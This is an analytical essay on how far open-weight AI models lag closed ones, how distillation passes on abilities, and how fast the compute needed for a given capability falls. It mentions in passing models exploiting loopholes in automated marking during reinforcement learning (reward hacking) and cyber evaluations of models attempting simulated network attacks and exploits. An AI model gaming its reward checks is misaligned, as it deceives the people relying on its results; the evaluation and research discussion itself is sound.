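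When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at designing web pages and other front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier on cyber tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

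K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it six and seven times. Open models had therefore caught up in being able to carry out such an attack at all, but they still did so far less reliably.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a job of 20 independent steps 67% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it only 36% of the time. Two models can therefore look almost equal on short questions but perform very differently when they work alone for hours, which is increasingly how people use them.

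Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the two institutes that assessed it could run only a few tests, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks and didn't give a lag in months. Missing tests can also bias a lag, making it look too short if nobody tested the first closed model to reach a level, or too long if nobody tested the first open one. In October 2025, Epoch AI lacked enough results for two recent open models and noted that the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

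Even with a complete set of runs, scores depend on the settings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt Z.ai had recommended. The amount of computing a model may use for each answer matters more. On version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at maximum effort, for about $10 a task, and only 35 at low effort, for about $1. K3.1 Pro scored 46. For a user who would never pay for maximum effort, Opus 5.5's lead over K3.1 Pro is smaller than the headline gap suggests, and Opus 5.5 may even be behind.

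### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements compare open models with released closed models, but companies also hold back some models for reasons of safety, cost or competition. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released a version of it on 16 April 2025, so any lag measured from the release leaves out 117 days.

An open-weight model's lag behind the best model in existence is the measured lag plus the time the company kept the closed model to itself before releasing it. OpenAI held back o3 for 117 days. If Anthropic had held back Claude Fable 5.1 for as long, K3.1 Pro's release-day lag would be 64 + 117 = 181 days, or six months instead of two. Nobody outside the companies knows how long most models were held back, and the time may vary a great deal.

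Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro for some time before releasing it, so a comparison of the two companies' technical abilities should subtract that delay. But for a foreign ministry that waits for the download, both delays add to the age of the model it gets.

### A constant lag when progress speeds up

The capability gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which the frontier is moving. Epoch's figures fit this well. The gap averaged 7 points with a lag of 3.5 months up to October 2025, and 8 points with a lag of four months in early 2026, or two points per month of lag in both periods. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models began improving by four points a month and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points.

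Some skills already improve much faster than the average. On Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. If the rise was steady, a seven-month lag amounts to about 36 percentage points, which would put open models at about 44% when the best score was 80%.

Some evidence suggests that the frontier is speeding up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. A steady lag of three or four months can then hide a widening gap in capability, and the tests may be too easy to show it. The followers would still be doing well, since keeping a constant lag behind an accelerating leader requires them to accelerate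 just as much.

Whether the wider gap hurts a state depends on what it uses the model for. Once an open model can translate official documents well enough, the closed models' lead makes little difference for that task. But if cyber defenders rely on open models and their opponents use the best closed ones, the same time lag would leave the defenders with a larger gap in ability. AISI points out that defenders with access to closed models can use the lag to prepare before attackers can download similar abilities. Faster progress, however, gives them more to prepare for in the same few months.

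## How does distillation pass on a model's abilities, and how much can it add?

A developer that doesn't want to wait for the next open-weight release can train its own model using an existing one, called the teacher. There are three main ways to do this, and the choice depends partly on whether the developer has the teacher's weights or can only buy its answers.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

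In the original form of distillation, the student copies the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) to transfer the abilities of large models to small ones that cost less to run.

Suppose a teacher model has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It might give "Canberra" a probability of 97%, "Sydney" 2.9% and "Paris" 0.1%. Its written answer shows the student only that Canberra is right. The probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more plausible mistake than Paris, which helps the student with other questions about Australia.

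Probabilities this small have little effect on training unless the developer magnifies them. A model first gives each possible answer *i* a score *zᵢ*, then turns the scores into probabilities:

*qᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it to 2 changes the probabilities in the example to 83%, 14% and 3%. The developer runs both models at the same raised temperature and adjusts the student to minimise

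*L* = −(1 − λ) *T*² Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* log *qᵢ* − λ log *q_c*

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the raised temperature. The first term is smallest when they are equal. In the second term, *q_c* is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1, so this term pulls the student towards the correct answer when the teacher is wrong. Hinton and colleagues got the best results with a small λ. The factor *T*² offsets the first term's weaker effect on the weights at higher temperatures.

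They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test images. It had learned about the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

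A teacher with a vocabulary as large as Kimi K3's would supply about 160,000 probabilities for every token. A developer normally needs the teacher's weights to get all of them. The teacher and student should also divide text into the same tokens, or their probabilities won't correspond.

### Training on written answers

The second method needs only the teacher's written answers, preferably with its reasoning. The developer fine-tunes the student to predict this text token by token, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

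Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that training a student on a teacher's answers pushes it in the same direction, on average, as matching the teacher's full probabilities, because the answers are samples from those probabilities. But each answer contains less information than the full probabilities. In the Australian example, a developer would have to ask the question about 34 times to see "Sydney" once.

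Any service that returns text makes it technically possible to train another model on its answers, even if the terms forbid this. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that paid services don't provide the data a developer needs to match the original model's probabilities. Most of what people now call distilling a closed model is therefore training on synthetic data. Companies also often hide their models' raw reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training.

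A student trained this way learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has had no practice in recovering, and the errors can build up over a long task. It can also pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation deals with the first of these problems by having the student generate the answers. The teacher then calculates the probability it would have given each token. The penalty for a token is log *q* − log *p*, where *q* is the student's probability for it and *p* is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero.

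In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model must work out how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treats the question as arithmetic and overlooks that ice melts. The teacher's probabilities produce large penalties at the phrases where the reasoning goes wrong, but not at the final answer, which follows from the earlier mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole attempt a single score, so the student would get much less information about where it went wrong.

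This extra information can save a lot of computing. Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned a small model on written answers until it scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

Thinking Machines Lab tried a similar experiment and raised a model's AIME score from 60% to 70%. It estimates that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computing that further training on written answers would have needed. The one-thirtieth figure counts the computing needed to generate those answers. The company didn't run the training on written answers to the end, though, and it sells a training service that supports on-policy distillation.

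This method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Ordinary paid services don't offer these, so in practice a developer needs open weights or the provider's cooperation. A closed model can still score complete attempts, and the developer can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. But Nathan Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, considers such scores unreliable and the strongest models too expensive for this work. An open-weight model can therefore be a more useful teacher than a somewhat stronger closed one.

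### What DeepSeek-R1's students could do

The best-known experiment comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model, R1, and then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 written examples. About 600,000 of them contained reasoning from an intermediate version of R1, which DeepSeek included only if it reached a correct answer. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models afterwards.

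DeepSeek trained these students only on written text, although Epoch AI describes them as trained on the teacher's probabilities. A developer could therefore have done the same through any service that showed the teacher's reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of questions that R1 and its four Qwen2.5 students answered correctly. MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%.

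| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student scored within ten points of R1 on all three tests, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total (about 37 billion active at a time). Below 14 billion parameters, scores fell sharply on AIME and GPQA but much less on MATH. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so their mathematics scores probably overstate their general ability.

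The smallest student's results were uneven. It scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it scored lower than GPT-4o on GPQA (33.8% to 49.9%) and on a programming test (16.9% to 32.9%). A state with such a model could truthfully claim to have beaten a famous American one at competition mathematics, but this would reveal little about its national AI capability.

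The fine-tuning took very little computing. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totalled 4.3 billion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them three times would take about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24, about 1,600 times as many. However, the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done, also took a great deal of computing.

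### How much computing distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates from these results how much more pretraining compute a model would have needed to get the same scores without distillation. It would have needed several times as much for GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude more (at least 100 times as much) for MATH.

Higher running costs offset part of this saving. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. A student that learns to reason at length like R1 also needs more computing for every answer.

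The saving for a broadly capable model is smaller and harder to measure. Epoch AI's best evidence is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the family's 32-billion-parameter model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The two models are the same size, so the Olmo model used roughly a sixth of the pretraining compute.

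Epoch AI says that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Olmo 3, claims only to have narrowed the gap with them. An improved version, Olmo 3.1, beat Qwen3 32B on seven of 16 tests but scored ten points lower on GPQA.

Distillation was only one reason for Olmo's efficiency. The institute also chose better pretraining text and used reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. That figure also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher models. Interconnects reports that synthetic data for Olmo 3 took millions of GPU hours. The main training run used 1,024 chips for 56 days, or about 1.4 million GPU hours. The hours aren't directly comparable because the institute used different machines, but the full saving must have been well below sixfold. A developer that buys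 answers from a closed model benefits from somebody else's chips instead, which is why Interconnects calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

OpenAI's "mini" models provide weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimates from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But mini models do worse on some tests, especially those that depend on remembering facts.

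Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. If the true factor were four, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would still be at a 2.5-fold disadvantage. The saving could be far greater for a state that wanted only a narrow capability, such as mathematics tutoring.

### How much is left to reinforcement learning

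Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks distillation is becoming less important because developers now do more reinforcement learning, so distillation provides a smaller share of a model's final performance. He says developers use a stronger model's answers, often to around a million questions, to start a new model reasoning. They then have to generate and filter more data, correct the model's behaviour and do a great deal of reinforcement learning.

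Beren Millidge (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case. Millidge calls distilled examples a cheap and efficient start, but says that the large gains come when the model practises on problems with answers a program can check. The hard parts are building varied practice tasks, stopping the model from exploiting loopholes in the marking, and keeping the whole system running. A teacher's answers don't help much with any of these. (Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so Millidge has experience of the method but also a reason to defend it.)

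Their best evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built before R1. DeepSeek took a pretrained base model and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems without any examples of how to reason. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program marked the answers. Training reinforced the attempts that scored above their group's average. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, only two points below the finished R1. This took 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000.

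R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese and was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 with more training, starting with a few thousand examples of reasoning. These were mostly R1-Zero's own solutions, rewritten to be easier to read, so R1 did not need a stronger model's reasoning to get started.

Other models may have influenced R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They therefore repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Reasoning can therefore develop without a teacher's examples, although the result in this small model was modest.

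Another DeepSeek experiment is less favourable to Lambert and Millidge. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's examples instead. Reinforcement learning from scratch also failed to produce useful gains on AIME in two of DeepSeek's own small models. R1-Zero shows that a developer with an excellent, very large base model can manage without a teacher, but a state with a much weaker base model could struggle.

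A good starting point matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* will succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. If distilled examples raise *p* from 0.1% to 10%, this probability rises from 1.6% to 81%, so about 50 times as many such problems become useful for training. R1-Zero's base model could already solve about one AIME problem in six, which gave it plenty of early successes.

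A developer can solve this problem without a teacher by generating many attempts and fine-tuning on the few correct ones, but Millidge accepts that this uses more computing. Developers can also pay people to write solutions. Millidge says that American companies already spend billions of dollars on this, and argues that training on the outputs of those companies' models is a much cheaper way to get the same expertise indirectly.

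The two sides are partly answering different questions. R1's students got their reasoning ability from R1, which got most of its own from reinforcement learning. Once a model has this ability, copying it into a small model can be much cheaper than developing it again, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

The balance also depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does. After fine-tuning on teachers' written answers, the small 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 70.1% on a group of tests. Preference tuning (learning to favour better answers over worse ones) and reinforcement learning together added only four points. Companies near the frontier do much more reinforcement learning, so Lambert and Millidge are probably right about those companies' models, but imitation may provide most of the benefit for a smaller project.

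Distillation also can't replace the part of reinforcement learning that takes the most computing power, which is generating the attempts the model learns from. These have to be the model's own, so the developer can't buy them from another company. When the Allen Institute for AI trained its 32-billion-parameter model, 20 of its 28 servers generated attempts and eight updated the weights. A state with few chips could buy a million answers from a strong teacher model and still lack the computing power for this stage.

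Lambert expects the strongest models to be useful teachers when a follower enters a new field. One example is research-level physics, where American models have been far ahead on one benchmark. Training on answers from one of these models could help a follower's model solve its first problems in the field.

### Why the strongest model may be the wrong teacher

Lambert adds that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model, and several experiments support this. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared three teachers for a 7-billion-parameter student. Reasoning from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model helped more than reasoning from either of the other two, which each had around 120 billion parameters. This is probably because the Qwen model's way of reasoning was closest to the student's, so training could improve the student's way of reasoning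 without replacing it.

Olmo 3 had a similar problem. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2% on a group of tests, and an early 7-billion-parameter Olmo averaged 70.3%. When the institute continued to fine-tune Olmo on Qwen's answers, Olmo's score fell to 64.5%. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Olmo had already learned from better examples. They then paired each of Qwen's answers with one from a tiny Qwen model that scored only 35.1%, and trained Olmo to prefer the better answer in each pair, which raised its score to 72.9%.

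Distillation can also fail when the teacher's style matches the student's. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which other researchers had improved through reinforcement learning. They used on-policy distillation to train it to imitate a 7-billion-parameter model, also distilled from R1, that scored slightly higher. The smaller model lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. The result was nearly the same when they used its own earlier version as the teacher. Both teachers had been trained on the same data, so the larger one added nothing new, and imitating it erased the student's recent improvements.

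Stronger teachers did help when they had learned something new. In two model families, Li and colleagues found that students gained much more from teachers with extra reinforcement learning than from teachers of the same size without it. They also got distillation to work in some cases where it had failed by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers, which brought the two models' styles closer together.

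These experiments used small student models, so the results may not fully apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They still suggest that a follower without access to the best closed model loses less than the difference in benchmark scores implies. It may do just as well with a weaker open-weight teacher, particularly since it can see that teacher's reasoning and calculate its output probabilities.

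### When a student can pass its teacher

Pure imitation doesn't train a student to outperform its teacher. The loss is lowest when the two behave identically, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. A smaller student usually can't match the teacher exactly, even after good training, because it has fewer weights in which to store facts and skills.

The choice of examples also limits what a student model can learn from its teacher. Mathematics and programming made up three quarters of the examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. A student can't learn much about tax law or Swahili from such a collection, even if its teacher is good at both.

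A student can outperform its teacher if its training includes some signal of which answers are right, besides imitation. A developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers, as DeepSeek did with R1's reasoning. If a teacher solves a type of problem 60% of the time, the student then learns only from the successful attempts. Combining several teachers can also help. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models and distilled their average predictions into one model the same size as each of the ten. It classified 60.8% of short sound segments correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained normally and 61.1% for the ten together.

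A student can outperform a single teacher of its own size. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used a teacher that solved 20.5% of a set of school mathematics problems and a student that began at 14.4%. After distillation, the student scored higher than the teacher. Both starting scores were low, which left a lot of room for improvement, so this result may be weak evidence about today's strongest models.

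Reinforcement learning is the most promising way to get past a strong teacher, because the reward depends on whether an attempt works, not on what the teacher would have done. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers for one stage of Olmo's training, but Olmo 3.1 later scored 68.1% to Qwen's 37.3% on a test of following precise instructions. A program can check whether such instructions have been followed, and Olmo had trained on tens of thousands of them. In the smaller Olmo model, reinforcement learning raised the score on the same test from 28.3% to 41.6%.

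Olmo 3.1 still trailed Qwen3 32B on most of the tests, including graduate-level science. To surpass a teacher on every test, a developer would probably need a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning, as Guo and colleagues also conclude about going beyond existing models. Both take a lot of computing, so a state that turned to distillation because it was short of chips would find surpassing the teacher the hardest step.

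## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

A state that can't afford to train a good base model today can wait until training one takes less compute. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. Suppose the first model to reach some level took 10^25 operations to train. With a catch-up rate of five, a developer could reach that level with 2 × 10^24 operations a year later and 4 × 10^23 the year after.

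### Two meanings of algorithmic progress

The catch-up rate applies only to capabilities that some developer has already reached. People also use "algorithmic progress" to mean the gains that better methods bring to the most capable models. Epoch AI expresses this as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If a developer's methods become four times as efficient and it still trains with 10^26 operations, its new model should be as good as one trained with 4 × 10^26 operations using the old methods.

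Researchers can't check this directly because nobody trained the larger model with the old methods. They have to use smaller models to estimate how it would have performed. The catch-up rate is easier to measure, since measuring it requires only each model's release date, test scores and training compute.

The catch-up rate can differ a lot from the rate at which better methods advance the frontier. Suppose nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Distillation might let a developer match the best existing model with 10^24, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better model with 10^25. Followers also know that a capability is possible, and may have read how the leader achieved it. A high catch-up rate is therefore only weak evidence that better methods are advancing the frontier quickly.

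### Estimates of threefold and sixfold a year

The best-known estimate of the catch-up rate is a factor of about three per year. Anson Ho and colleagues published it in 2024, after fitting a statistical model to the performance, size, amount of training data and release date of language models from 2012 to 2023. They considered only pretraining. According to Epoch AI, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 with newer data included.

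The 2024 analysis assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who has also estimated the rate, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

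*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the capability score and *F* is the training compute. The slope *k* describes how much the score rises when a developer uses more compute with the same methods, and *b* describes the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

Estimating *k* required models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a catch-up rate of e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about six a year.

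Small errors in *k* have a large effect on the catch-up rate because *k* is in the exponent. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a *k* of 0.12 and a rate of 20. The full range of rates across the three families is 1 to 50.

The same figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the frontier's progress comes from better methods. Frontier models gained 0.55 points a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year without any increase in compute, so they account for roughly half of the progress. The 0.3 figure is also uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points.

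### Following one capability level

A more direct method is to pick a capability level and measure how the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. Ho and colleagues put their version in an appendix because they considered it less reliable. Its central estimate was 10×, with results ranging from 2× to 400×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) uses this approach as its main method, combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks.

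For example, 22 models in the main data set reached a score of 40 on that index, the first on 20 January 2025. Scher kept only the models that used less training compute than every earlier model at that level, which left six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their training compute falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, so the catch-up rate is 10^1.22, or about 16.5. The six models came out within eight months, during which the line fell about sixfold, so the annual figure assumes that this pace would have continued.

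Scher did the same for other levels. The table shows the results for six of them, with the range of rates found by leaving out one record-setting model at a time.

| Score | Models that reached it | Record-setting models | Catch-up rate | Range when one is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9 | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210 | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17 | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26 | 21 to 9,500 |
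| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16.5 | 8.5 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000 | 3,300 to 210,000 |

The median across all levels is 16. Scher's average of the slopes, weighted towards levels with better data, is 57. The headline range of 16 to 60 comes from these two results. After considering other research, Scher expected a rate of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

The weighted average depends heavily on the score of 45. Without that level, it would fall from 57 to about 25. The first model to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later, probably with much less. The difference reflects Grok 3's inefficiency rather than a huge saving discovered during that week.

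Errors in the compute estimates can also raise the rate. The method uses the lowest compute estimate at each capability level, so it is likely to select a model whose compute has been badly underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of around 200 because of a few such errors, which Scher then corrected.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote Ho et al., thought that Scher's estimate was too high and the method unreliable. He first suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B caused the high figures, since many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah accepted that his suspicion was wrong, but still considered the fall in the average significant for the removal of only two models.

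Shah's better argument was that the results were too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. Across versions of the analysis, the rate at individual capability levels varied from 1.2 to more than 19,000, and including Grok 4 produced figures above ten quadrillion. Scher agreed that this was a reason to distrust any exact number. But even the lower results were generally above three, the rate Scher had previously believed.

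The table gives Scher some support, because leaving out any one model never reduces the rate below about eight at these six levels. But at a score of 10, where only three models set records, leaving one out can reduce the rate to 1.2. This check also can't detect a bias that affects most recent models in the same way, and Shah suggested two such biases.

Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, or to have had the answers in their training data. Scher acknowledged this as an important limitation. It probably inflates the catch-up rate, particularly for open-weight models, which do relatively worse on private tests than on public ones.

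The other is that reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute, as Scher's own comparison of two Alibaba models shows. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher with about an eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10^23 operations). But it generated about 60 million tokens during the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices Scher considered most representative, testing it cost $38, about 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

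Longer answers explain at most part of the saving, because the two models were already about equally capable before post-training. But training compute alone is a poor guide to the total cost of a reasoning model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Scher cites, accounted for the number of tokens and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms.

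Scher replied that inference is often cheap enough not to matter. In one AI hacking experiment, each successful exploit cost about $24, so the importance of a dangerous capability depends mostly on whether a model has it at all. Shah preferred to look at economically useful tasks, for which the cost of running a model matters. Shah's argument probably applies better to a state that wants to provide AI to millions of people, since it could easily spend more on running a model than on training it. Scher's argument is stronger for a state that needs a model for only a few valuable tasks.

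Scher and Shah ended up closer than their argument suggests. Shah agreed that a catch-up rate of three was too low, and both made forecasts using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the baseline, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 65.9 in September 2025. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the most efficient model to score 65 would take about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a nearly 13-fold reduction, with an 80% range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24, but said this measure would probably overstate real catch-up progress.

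The deadline has passed, but nobody seems to have published a result for either forecast. Settling them would be difficult because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Somebody would have to run the old tests on recent small models and find out how much compute was used to train them. The models would be small because Shah's central figure is enough compute to train one with 3 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

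### How much comes from better data

Epoch AI's essay on the catch-up rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, gives a best guess of about ten, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A rate of ten would compound to almost a millionfold saving over the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the essay, better algorithms are unlikely to explain all of this saving, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

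Better data could explain much of the rest. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now select and process text much more carefully, pay experts to write examples, and generate synthetic data for the tasks they care about. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. Distillation can save a particularly large amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took only 3% of the compute.

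*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, goes further. It argues that better learning algorithms have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the adoption of the Transformer (the basic design of today's language models) and one major correction to how developers balanced model size against data. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the post, lists many techniques in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models that the post's main source had not tested. They include new ways to divide a model into experts and a training method that kept the loss stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. The tenfold limit may therefore be too low, although a list of techniques doesn't show how much compute they save together.

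The sceptical post also examines nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, fivefold from better learning algorithms and eightfold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed for training, which on this breakdown fell 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

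That is well below the other estimates, but the breakdown is a guess. The models are also tiny, and some improvements save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a higher rate, of two to five.

A follower can use any published algorithm, but the leaders usually keep their best data secret. Distillation recovers some of the value of that data. Scher deliberately included distilled models because followers will normally learn from existing models when they can. A state therefore can't add the savings from distillation to Scher's catch-up rate, which already includes them. If the state lost access to good teacher models, its rate would probably be lower.

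### The acceleration in pretraining loss

Scher's data end in 2025. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposes that AI companies use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

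Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because each tenfold increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before.

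This doesn't mean the catch-up rate has also risen sevenfold, because OpenAI could have reduced its loss with better methods, more compute or both. To separate the effects of methods and compute, researchers would need to know how much compute each model took.

The timing may also be specific to OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described its new pretrained model of around March 2026 in similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either the slow or the fast rate. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 took roughly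 four years, or about 0.06 a year, which is almost three times the slow rate but well under half the fast one.

The measurements are also open to doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

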